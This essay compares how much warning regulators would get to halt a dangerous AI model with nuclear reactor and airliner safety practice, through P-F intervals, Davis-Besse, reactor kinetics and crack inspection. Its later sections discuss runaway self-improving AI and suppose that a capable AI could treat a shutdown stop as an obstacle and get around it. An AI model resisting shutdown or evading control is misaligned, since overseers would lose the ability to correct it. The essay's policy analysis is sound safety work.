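# Would a regulator get enough warning to halt a dangerous AI model? A comparison with reactors and aircraft

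## What counts as enough warning to stop a dangerous technology?

Governments allow companies to run nuclear reactors and fly airliners on the understanding that a regulator can shut down a reactor or ground every aircraft of a given type. That power protects people only if the regulator learns of the danger early enough to use it. Many people now want a similar regulator for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Others doubt that such a regulator would work, partly because the dangers of an AI model might not show until it is too late to act.

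Several writers on AI regulation have drawn comparisons with older industries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, argues for a new American agency and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described a possible agreement between the AI industry and the US administration on a body like the one that polices American securities brokers. In June, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI regulation to aviation regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would have outside testers examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as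 the Federal Aviation Administration can with an unsafe aircraft. He thinks later systems may be less like airplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear material, which would need stricter rules.

A test before release suits a product that doesn't change afterward. Nuclear and banking regulators go further and monitor a small number of firms continuously. In the United States, resident inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. Advocates of the same supervision for AI companies argue that how often a regulator needs to inspect depends on how fast safety can deteriorate. If a product hardly changes after approval, a thorough initial review and occasional audits are enough, but a bank can go from sound to failing between two scheduled examinations. These advocates argue that AI changes at least as fast, and that a company may use its most capable model for its own research well before releasing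 it to the public, so a test timed to the release would come late.

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that safety tests before release are unlikely to work because the risks are so broad, people can use a model in so many ways, and the technology develops so quickly. Nuclear inspectors have enrichment plants to visit, whereas anyone holding an AI model can copy it in seconds. He sees some merit in bank-style supervision, but notes that a bank needs a charter and deposit insurance from the government that supervises it, whereas an AI company could move. That last objection concerns jurisdiction, while the others concern timing, as does Jacek Krywko's worry in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating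 them.

### The P-F interval

Maintenance engineers call the warning time before a failure the P-F interval, a term John Moubray coined in his work on preventive maintenance. P stands for potential failure, which NAVAIR's *Guidelines for the Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (2005), a US Navy manual, defines as a detectable condition indicating that a failure will occur. F stands for functional failure, the point at which the part stops doing its job.

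*Introduction to the PF interval*, a talk by the maintenance consultant Sandy Dunn, uses the example of a bearing. A worn bearing first vibrates, then gets noisy, then hot, and may smoke just before it seizes. For the same bearing, the P-F interval, which is the time between detecting a problem and failure, is long for an engineer with a vibration sensor and very short for one who waits for smoke. Warning time depends on the test as well as on the hazard, and a better test can lengthen it without any change to the machine.

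The interval between warning and failure also has to be reasonably consistent. If a bearing always fails between a week and ten days after the alarm, Dunn says, an engineer can plan around that. If it is sometimes a day and sometimes a month, the alarm is not much use. NAVAIR gives an example of three similar parts with intervals of 650, 700 and 920 hours. Where a failure could kill someone, the engineer must plan for the shortest. Reliabilityweb's *rcm on condition task interval determination* gives the conventional rule of inspecting at half the P-F interval, which here would mean every 325 hours. If nobody can establish a dependable minimum, NAVAIR says the engineer should look for a different sign that shows earlier. Failing that, the engineer should stop relying on inspection and either replace the part at a fixed age or redesign it.

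Dunn prefers to calculate the longest permissible gap between inspections as the P-F interval minus the time it takes to act on a bad result, rather than use the rule of half. If acting takes longer than the whole P-F interval, no inspection schedule can prevent the failure.

### A test for regulators

The same subtraction works for a regulator. The *lead time*, W, runs from the first moment at which someone could detect a hazard to the moment when it does harm or nobody can undo it any more. Against it stands the *response time*, which has four parts:

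- I, the longest gap between inspections
- E, the time to assess what an inspection found
- D, the time to decide on a halt
- X, the time to carry the halt out

A regulator can count on halting the hazard in time only if

W > I + E + D + X

The gap between inspections enters at its full length because a hazard may first become detectable just after an inspector has left.

In an invented example, a corroding pipe in a chemical plant bursts 40 days after a gauge could first detect the thinning. An inspector measures the pipe every 14 days, a laboratory needs 7 days to confirm a bad reading, the regulator takes 5 days to decide, and the operator needs 2 days to shut the plant down safely. The response time is 14 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 28 days, which leaves 12 days to spare.

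If the pipe instead carries a harsher chemical and corrodes twice as fast, W falls to 20 days. The inspector, the laboratory and the regulator work as before, but in the worst case they are now 8 days late. They are in time only if the thinning first becomes measurable more than 8 days after an inspection, because the next inspection then comes soon enough. That covers only 6 days of every 14, so the chance of being in time is less than half.

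Daily inspections would save the plant, because the total would be 1 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 15 days. If W were only 10 days, even a gauge that read the pipe every second would not help, because the steps after the reading take 14 days. Continuous supervision of AI companies has the same limit. It brings I close to zero but does much less to shorten E, D and X, although a supervisor who already knows the company well may judge and decide faster than a stranger would.

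The test also assumes that inspections never miss a problem. If an inspector might overlook the thinning once, the effective gap between inspections is 28 days instead of 14. Even the slowly corroding pipe then fails the test, because the response time is 42 days and the lead time is only 40.

### How developers make and release an AI model

An AI model consists of its *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it responds to an input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Developers produce them in a *training run*, a continuous computation that lasts from days to months. In the long first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text and other data. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it toward behaviour that scores well. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model,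 called *checkpoints*, and can test each one separately.

A finished model often goes into *internal use* first, when the developer's own staff work with it, sometimes before the public knows it exists. The developer may then release it as a *hosted model*, which runs on computers the developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can cut off access later. Or the developer may publish the weights, making it an *open-weight model*. Anyone can then download it, and no one can recall the copies.

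A *halt* can mean stopping a training run, internal use or a release, or withdrawing a model after its release. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is published, so the lead time ends on the day of publication, even if the first harm comes a year later.

For a model still in the developer's hands, the closest equivalent to point F is the *danger threshold*, the level of capability at which the model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Severe harm would still require someone to misuse the model or the model itself to do something harmful, so measuring lead time only up to the threshold is cautious. To get any warning before a model crosses it, a developer or regulator sets a lower *alert threshold*. Similarly, engineers with permanent sensors work out how much warning they need and then set the alarm at the level that provides it, as Assetivity's *Is the PF Interval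 relevant in the world of big data?* explains.

Engineers can set a useful alarm for a bearing because they know roughly how long it takes to go from the alarm to seizure. To learn that precisely, they may have to run bearings until they fail or nearly fail. Nobody would want to collect such data for AI by letting catastrophes happen. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compare the safety policies of 12 AI companies with practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They point out that older industries improved their safety step by step by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, which would leave no second attempt. They recommend building safety margins into the thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The right margin depends on how fast a model goes from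 the alert threshold to the danger threshold, and people disagree about that speed.

### Why AI might give less warning

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and full case that AI is different. The white paper has 24 authors, from AI companies, universities and research institutes, and describes three problems.

The first is unexpected capabilities. As developers add computing power and data, a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly, but particular abilities can improve quite suddenly, though some researchers dispute this. Nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. Abilities can also grow after release, when customers train the model further on their own data or connect it to new tools. Users found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. So a hazard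 may first become detectable after the last scheduled test, and members of the public may be the ones who find it.

A released model is also difficult to make safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. A partial halt, such as an order to block one kind of request, may therefore seem quick but leave the hazard in place.

The third problem is rapid spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. Thieves could take a model even before its release. Competitors are slower, but Anderljung and colleagues found that they commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years.

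Much of this was still a forecast in 2023. According to the 2023 paper, the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on the scale it described. By June 2026, Amodei thought the danger was no longer just a forecast, at least for hacking. He cited his own company's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that leading models pose very real risks to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

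The three problems weaken the case for a regulator to different degrees. Leaky safeguards and rapid spread matter a great deal once people outside the developer can use a model, but much less if the regulator finds the hazard while the weights are still well guarded on the developer's computers. A dangerous ability that appears with no earlier sign would do the most to undermine the comparison with reactors and aircraft.

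AI companies' safety plans assume that there will be enough warning. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spells out this assumption and describes the usual procedure. A developer lists the ways a future model could do harm and picks *precursor* abilities that ought to appear before the dangerous ones. It designs tasks to stand in for those precursors and tries to get its current model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until it has sufficient precautions in place. This works only if the precursor appears early enough, in both time and computation, for testers to notice it before the dangerous ability arrives.

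That gap is a P-F interval, measured partly in computation instead of days. A developer that doubles its computing power gets through the same amount of computation in roughly half the time, so the lead time can shrink even if abilities develop in the same order and with the same amount of computation between them.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify the assumption that precursor abilities will appear early enough to give warning of a dangerous one, because no method exists for predicting whether there will be a gap between them or how large it will be. A precursor and the dangerous ability might have a common cause and appear together. A model might go from having few of the precursors to having all of them over a small increase in scale. The dangerous ability might not need the precursor at all, so tests for the precursor would give no warning. Or the testers might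 fail to draw out an ability that the model already has. Barnett and Thiergart still accept that some abilities probably come in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden way in for an attacker.

Barnett and Thiergart show that the gap is unproven, which is a weaker claim than that it is short. It could be months long. But NAVAIR does not let engineers assume a comfortable interval for safety-critical parts unless they can demonstrate it, and Barnett and Thiergart want much the same rule for AI. Developers would have to publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts would review them, and development would halt where the justification fell short. A naval engineer who cannot demonstrate the interval can follow the ordinary practice of replacing the part at a fixed age and keep the aircraft flying,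 whereas an AI regulator would have to stop a company before any test had found anything wrong.

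## How much warning do reactors give?

Some reactor hazards build up over years, and others get out of control in less than a second. In the United States, inspectors who work at the plant look for the slow ones. Designers rely on automatic equipment and the physics of the core, not on inspectors, to stop the fast ones.

### What a resident inspector can see

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first tried out resident inspectors in 1974 and launched a lasting programme in 1978, according to its *Resident Inspector Program* page. The NRC had about 150 of them in 2022, including at least two at every operating plant. To protect their objectivity, it discourages them from socializing with plant staff and limits them to seven years at any one plant.

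The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), part of its inspection manual, describes the inspectors' routine. They walk through the control room, look for alarms and worsening readings, and check whether the operators have noticed them. They read the plant's logs several times a week, sit in on the company's planning meetings and tour the areas where a breakdown would matter most. On a tour they look for corrosion, leaks, standing water, loose anchor bolts, cracked insulation and exhausted staff. If an issue will take more than about half an hour to look into, they open a formal inspection.

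Most of these faults persist, so an inspector who misses a corroding pipe once will usually get another chance to find it. Inspectors have a different job in an emergency, and the manual refers them to guidance on how to behave in the control room without intruding on the operators' response.

### Davis-Besse

On March 7, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid, or vessel head, is made of carbon steel six inches thick, and tubes pass through it. The water in the vessel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel. Some of the tubes had cracked, and the leaking water had corroded through the steel.

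Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's pressurized water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, gives its thickness as less than a third of an inch, while an NRC brochure gives about three-eighths. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way, the cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted if the emergency systems had then failed too.

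An NRC team concluded that corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse had gone undetected for at least four years, so the lead time was at least that long. In 2004 the agency estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, though it warned that nobody knew the rates of corrosion and cracking well. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant during those years, but unfilled posts left it short of staff to oversee the plant.

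There were many warning signs. Until mid-1998, the reactor lost at most about 0.06 gallons of water a minute to leaks that nobody could trace. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8. In 1999 the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve that had accounted for much of the leak, but the rate then stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. Nobody pressed the matter because the NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the tube beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit.

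Boric acid was also appearing all over the building. Before 1998 the air coolers had seldom needed cleaning, but workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some held rust particles. NRC inspection reports in 1999 described the problem as a distraction to plant personnel. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 the company showed one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector could not recall them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time.

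The resident inspectors had seen nearly all the signs they needed, but they didn't know what the signs meant and assumed that FirstEnergy did. Their reports did not reach the specialists who might have connected the signs, partly because the NRC's regional office did not routinely pass on information it considered unimportant. The office's post for a senior engineer responsible for the plant was also vacant, and the office rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections and questions.

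The NRC and the industry had considered this accident in 1993. They thought it unlikely because they expected someone to detect a leaking tube before the head suffered much damage, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. AI companies make much the same assumption about precursor abilities in their safety plans. At Davis-Besse, the early sign appeared years in advance, but people explained it away.

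Inspecting the steel directly would not have been a dependable substitute. A 1987 industry study had found that boric acid could eat away up to 4 inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through a six-inch head in 18 months. Workers could examine the head only with the reactor off, and Davis-Besse shut down to refuel about every two years, so at the worst rate the acid could eat through the head between two refuellings. Other countries were less willing to rely on inspection. France checked the tubes at every refuelling and eventually replaced heads that showed signs of cracking. Japan replaced the heads it thought most vulnerable before anyone had found a crack in them, much as a naval engineer replaces a part at a fixed age when its warning interval is uncertain.

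### The deadline that moved

The NRC eventually asked for an inspection, but because of a different fault. In the spring of 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its tubes, which could make a tube snap off. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling stop, scheduled for March 31, 2002.

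The case against waiting was strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September NRC staff judged that the plant failed four of the five safety principles they applied. The agency drafted an order to shut it down. But it had also decided that it needed direct proof of a leak before it could act, and nobody could get that proof without shutting down the reactor. GAO calls this a Catch-22. At the end of November FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, take some other precautions and shut it down by February 16. The NRC accepted and dropped the order.

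Of the steps in the lead-time formula, assessment and decision took far longer than a halt requires. NRC rules require a plant to shut down within 36 hours once someone finds a leak in this part of the reactor. The assessment took years. After the NRC's request, the decision took until the end of November, and the plant did not shut down until February, more than six months after the request. If the corrosion had been ten times as fast, those six months alone would have been too long.

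The margin was also smaller than four years suggests. On the NRC's most pessimistic estimate, the head could have failed by mid-April 2002, about two weeks after FirstEnergy had originally planned to stop the reactor. The workers who found the hole were there to look for cracks. They found about as many cracked tubes as NRC staff had predicted, but the hole surprised the agency and the industry, as the Energy Department's summary *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes.

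The NRC disputed parts of GAO's account. It said that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information, and that it already had enough guidance for deciding on shutdowns. It did make examinations of vessel heads more thorough and improve training for inspectors. In its current manual, the NRC tells resident inspectors to watch for changes in untraced leakage, compare them with radiation monitor readings, and keep the regional office informed.

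In March 2026 the commissioners voted for further changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by 25 years of safe operation. The annual total will fall from 2,018 hours to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, but under the commissioners' instructions, the team that examines how well a company finds and fixes its own problems will lose two members and come only every three years. At Davis-Besse the residents were close enough to the problem but had no one to tell them what they were looking at, so the loss of visiting inspectors may matter more than the number of residents suggests.

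### Why a chain reaction leaves time to react

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. *Reactivity*, written ρ, measures how far k is from 1. It equals (k − 1)/k, so a k of 1.001 means a reactivity of about 0.001.

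Suppose one generation of neutrons takes 0.0001 seconds. If every neutron came out at the moment an atom split, a reactivity of 0.001 would multiply the reactor's power by e (about 2.7) every 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1 seconds. Power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any human operator to control.

A small share of the neutrons, called *delayed neutrons*, come out late because they come from fragments of split atoms that take time to break down. The rest are *prompt neutrons*. In this example the delayed share, β, is 0.0065, or 0.65 percent. Fragments break down at different rates, but a common simplification treats them as one group with a single decay constant, λ, here 0.08 per second. The average wait is then 1/0.08 = 12.5 seconds.

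At a reactivity of 0.001, the prompt neutrons cannot keep the reaction going by themselves. They fall short by 0.0065 − 0.001 = 0.0055 in every generation. One late neutron therefore starts a burst that produces about 1/0.0055 = 182 neutrons and then dies out. Along the way the burst creates 182 × 0.0065 = 1.18 new fragments that will each release a late neutron in turn. So the stock of waiting fragments, and the power with it, grows by about 18 percent for each average wait of 12.5 seconds. The time T in which power grows by a factor of e is

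T ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ) = (0.0065 − 0.001)/(0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds

Engineers call T the reactor period. The fuller equation on the *Reactor Period* page of the US Department of Energy's training handbook has a separate term for prompt neutrons, but here it adds only about a tenth of a second. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred is delayed, but these neutrons limit how fast the whole reaction can grow. *Reactor Kinetics* (1993), a chapter of the same handbook, explains that operators can control how fast power changes because the reaction relies on delayed neutrons.

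The protection disappears once reactivity exceeds β. The prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone, a condition called *prompt critical*, and the period becomes the generation time divided by the excess over β. At a reactivity of 0.0075, the period is 0.0001/(0.0075 − 0.0065), or about 0.1 seconds.

| Reactivity | Time for power to grow by a factor of e |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 69 seconds |
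| 0.003 | about 15 seconds |
| 0.005 | about 4 seconds |
| 0.0075 | about 0.1 seconds |

If an operator needs a minute to understand what is happening, power more than doubles in the first case. Automatic shutdown is much quicker. Sensors read the neutron level continuously, and when it passes a preset limit, the system releases control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, the rods drop in within a few seconds. If the whole process takes three seconds, power rises by only about 4 percent at a reactivity of 0.001, but roughly doubles at 0.005.

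At a reactivity of 0.0075, power could grow by a factor of e thirty times in three seconds. In practice the core would overheat long before that, and either the heat would stop the reaction or the reactor would break apart. Automatic shutdown is therefore fast enough only when reactivity is low enough for delayed neutrons to control how quickly power grows. Designers have to keep reactivity from going higher, for instance by limiting how much any one rod can add and by choosing a core that loses reactivity as it heats up.

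A regulator plays no part in those three seconds, which are only the time needed to carry out the halt. Engineers assessed the hazard and decided on the halt years earlier, when they chose the limit that triggers it. The regulator can review the design before the plant opens, and resident inspectors can later watch the tests and repairs that keep the equipment working.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

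On March 28, 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down automatically within about ten seconds. But reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments of split atoms keep decaying. A valve had stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours before anyone blocked the line. By then the core was badly damaged. Two hours is too short for a regulator to send inspectors, weigh the evidence and issue an order. It would have been enough for the operators if they had understood their instruments, which gave a misleading indication of the valve's position.

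On April 26, 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded within about ten seconds of an operator pressing the emergency shutdown button, before the shutdown system could stop it. The control rods needed nearly twenty seconds to go in fully, and in the state the crew had brought the reactor to, their graphite tips briefly added reactivity on the way. A worse flaw in the design was that more heat turned more of the cooling water to steam, which raised reactivity and so produced still more heat.

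### The reactor analogy for runaway AI

Some people expect AI to behave more like Chernobyl than like Davis-Besse. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to frame the question of what would happen if an AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Thiergart also work.

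In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks and controlled the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. As they drew one rod out in steps, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006. For that value the one-group formula gives a doubling time of about 85 seconds, which is close enough for a rough approximation. Yudkowsky points out that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

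An observer who lacked the theory could not have told from the earlier readings that the last twelve inches were different. Fermi knew because he could calculate k. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands AI that well, so he sets out three possibilities. If each improvement in an AI makes the next one much harder to find, progress fizzles out. If the returns are about as good as those of the human economy, growth speeds up but people have some chance to react. Or an AI might improve its own software, or buy or steal more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. He calls such an AI "prompt critical". Slow steps like building chip factories would be the counterpart of delayed neutrons, and the AI would no longer depend on them.

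Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), leans on reactors more heavily. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of its online supplement, stresses how narrow the margin is. A reactor has to reach a k of 1 to be useful at all, and going about 0.65 percent further makes it explode, as the supplement puts it. (It would not explode like a bomb, for which Yudkowsky gives a k of around 2.3, but Chernobyl was bad enough.)

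The supplement also uses Fermi's pile to respond to people who want inspectors at AI companies. The pile had no containment building, and high-school dropouts stacked the bricks. It was safe because Fermi understood it, and inspectors would not have helped much if nobody had understood it. The supplement acknowledges that even good theory can fall short. The 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test had three times the yield its designers expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

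Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, doubts that the comparison proves much. He says historical analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI too powerful to stop, but Kraus finds that they never clearly explain why. Without such a break, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

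Another reply is that reactors did become controllable. Delayed neutrons occur naturally, but engineers built reactors that stay within the range where those neutrons determine how fast the power changes, lose reactivity as they heat up, and shut themselves down faster than a person could. On this view, the risk that a process could change too fast for its operators to react is a reason to design it carefully rather than abandon it.

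That reply applies to AI only if AI progress includes a slow step that the AI cannot skip. Training runs that take weeks or months might be such a step, and so might the supply of chips, but only while most of the improvement depends on them. An AI that got much better by rewriting the software around it would not have to wait for a new training run or more chips.

Developers would also need something to measure, with a known danger point. An engineer can work out the reactivity before moving a rod and compare it with the danger point of 0.0065. An AI company can set an alert threshold, but as Barnett and Thiergart argue, nobody has a method for working out how far it lies from the danger threshold. The quantity being measured might also change during operation. In Fermi's pile, the number of neutrons grew while k stayed where he had set it, but an AI that improved its own ability to do research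 would raise its own k, much as steam raised the reactivity of Chernobyl's reactor. Improvements that get harder to find would instead lower k, much as some cores lose reactivity when they heat up, and Yudkowsky's first possibility amounts to this.

Finally, a regulator would need a stop, perhaps an automatic one, that works faster than the growth and that the AI cannot get around. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out. A capable AI pursuing a goal might treat a stop as an obstacle, so a test that shows the stop works on today's model may not show that it will work on the next one.

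If Kraus is right to doubt a clean break, and dangerous abilities grow gradually, developers can learn how AI behaves from weaker models and adjust their safety margins, much as Fermi took a reading each time the control rod came out a little further. But tests on weaker models will look reassuring until just before dangerous abilities appear if those abilities arrive suddenly.

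## How much warning do aircraft give?

An airliner can fail because its metal has slowly cracked or because its designers made a mistake. Cracks usually take years to become dangerous, and engineers have a well-tested method for finding them in that time. A design mistake is present from the first flight and may go unnoticed until it causes a crash.

### Inspecting for cracks

On every flight the wings flex and the cabin pressure stretches the fuselage. After thousands of flights, this repeated load can start a small crack, which further flights lengthen. Engineers cannot rule out this process, called fatigue, so they calculate how long a cracked structure will stay strong enough and schedule inspections to find the crack before then. This method is called *damage tolerance*. According to its *Airworthiness standards*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required it for new types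 of airplane since 1978. Since the 1980s the FAA has also made the operators of most large airliners run such inspection programmes.

In an invented example, a crack becomes detectable after 20,000 flights and critical after 50,000, when the part can no longer carry its required loads. The P-F interval is therefore 30,000 flights. By the rule of half, mechanics inspect the part every 15,000 flights, or every five years if the aircraft makes 3,000 flights a year. The inspection at 15,000 flights comes too early to find the crack, but those at 30,000 and 45,000 both fall inside the interval. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of finding the crack, mechanics will miss it both times in 1 case in 100.

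The FAA gives guidance on the method in *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011). An FAA directive on the DC-10 airliner (2005) also uses the rule of half, requiring airlines to repeat inspections at half an interval called ΔNDI, for "nondestructive inspection". For the first inspection, the FAA (1998) considered how long a crack would take to grow from a flaw missed at the factory. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of an engineering handbook, explains that the structure has to last longer than the planned gap between inspections because cracks may grow faster in service than in a laboratory.

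A crack grows faster as it gets longer. In aluminium, the growth per flight is roughly proportional to the third or fourth power of the stress intensity, which rises with the square root of the crack's length. If the power is four, a crack twice as long grows four times as fast. Suppose the crack in the example becomes detectable at 2 millimetres and critical at 40 millimetres.

| Length of crack | Flights so far | Time left |
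|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 20,000 | 10 years |
| 4 mm | about 35,800 | nearly 5 years |
| 8 mm | about 43,700 | about 2 years |
| 16 mm | about 47,600 | about 9 months |
| 32 mm | about 49,600 | about 7 weeks |

The crack takes more than half the interval to double in length. A mechanic whose method detects only cracks of 16 millimetres or longer would miss it at 45,000 flights, and the part would fail before the next inspection.

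Engineers can draw up such a table because they can simulate a part's working life ahead of time. A test rig can apply the loads of a whole flight to an airframe in minutes, so the test airframe can go through more simulated flights than any aircraft in service has flown. If it cracks, the manufacturer learns of the problem before any customer's aircraft has flown that many flights.

Halting an aircraft is also very quick, because it is already in the hangar when a mechanic finds the crack, and it stays there until someone repairs it. Almost all of the response time is the wait between inspections, which is why inspections several years apart can be safe.

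### Aloha Airlines 243

On April 28, 1988, about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, while Boeing's design goal for the type was 75,000. Where two sheets of the fuselage skin overlapped, the glue had come loose, and small cracks had started at many of the rivet holes. These cracks joined up, whereas Boeing had expected a single long crack to run until a reinforcing strap turned it and opened a flap in the skin, letting the air out fairly gently. A row of cracks can be critical while each one is still short, so an inspection interval calculated for a single crack is too long.

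The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates crashes, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. One passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not tell the crew.

Aloha also scheduled its heaviest checks by hours in the air when it should have counted flights, because each flight stretched the fuselage once. Its flights between the islands averaged only about 24 minutes, so the aircraft had made many more flights than was usual for its hours. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it tested its models every few months while steadily adding computing power.

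Ten years later the FAA required enough testing of complete airframes to show that such widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's planned life. It now also requires manufacturers to set a *limit of validity*, the number of flights or hours for which the engineering evidence supports the maintenance programme. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond that limit, even if it looks sound.

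### UPS 2976

On November 4, 2025, the left engine came off a UPS MD-11 cargo plane as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane crashed, killing its three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

The engine hung from a pylon under the wing. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs held a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attached the pylon to the wing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, from January 2026, reports fatigue cracking around the whole circumference of the bearing's outer ring. The fatigue cracking covered about 75 percent of the broken surface, and the rest broke from overload. The ring had split in two, which put uneven loads on the lugs. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs.

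The aircraft had made 21,043 flights. Special inspections were not due until 29,200 flights for the lugs and 28,000 for the wing fitting they attached to. Mechanics had last given the mount a detailed visual inspection in October 2021. On October 18, 2025, 17 days before the crash, they greased the pylon's bearings as part of a routine task.

The first special inspection of the lugs was originally due at 19,900 flights. About ten years before the crash, Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait longer so that they could do more heavy maintenance at one time. The FAA agreed after a month's review, according to the Altoona Mirror's *NTSB* (2026), a news report on the NTSB's hearing that May. On the old schedule, mechanics would have examined the lugs 1,143 flights before the crash, or nearly two years at the aircraft's average rate. They might have found a crack, depending on how fast it grew.

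Even the old schedule set the first inspection far too late. The bearing failures that the NTSB documented from 2002 to 2009 happened after 6,058 to 13,650 flights, and in the earliest of these the lug had already cracked. NAVAIR's rule of planning for the shortest interval would have put the first inspection before 6,058 flights.

Airlines had found ten failures of this bearing on other MD-11s since 2002. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) traces who knew about them. Boeing received reports of seven and the FAA of four, but only two failures were reported to both, and one to neither. Boeing assessed the 2007 case and told the FAA that it was "not a safety issue", reasoning that a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail and that one lug would hold if the other broke. It left the cracked lug out of the letter it sent to airlines in 2008. UPS read the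 letter and decided it didn't need to do anything.

The damage-tolerance calculation also had a gap. Engineers had classed the lugs, but not the bearing inside them, as parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Boeing then used a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's original certification to justify the later inspection, even though airlines had already found that a broken bearing could damage the lugs. The calculation of how long a lug lasts may be correct while the bearing is sound, but it is no use once the bearing has broken.

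A rare fault was also hard to notice among the many others reported. *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds* (Rosenblatt) reports that an FAA manager told the hearing Boeing aircraft are involved in more than 20,000 service disruptions a year. He said the FAA would analyse the trend in cockpit smoke, which occurs about 100 times a year, but not in four broken bearings over 14 years. That approach makes sense for faults that are dangerous only when they become common, but it is a poor rule for a fault that can bring down an aircraft the first time it leads to complete failure.

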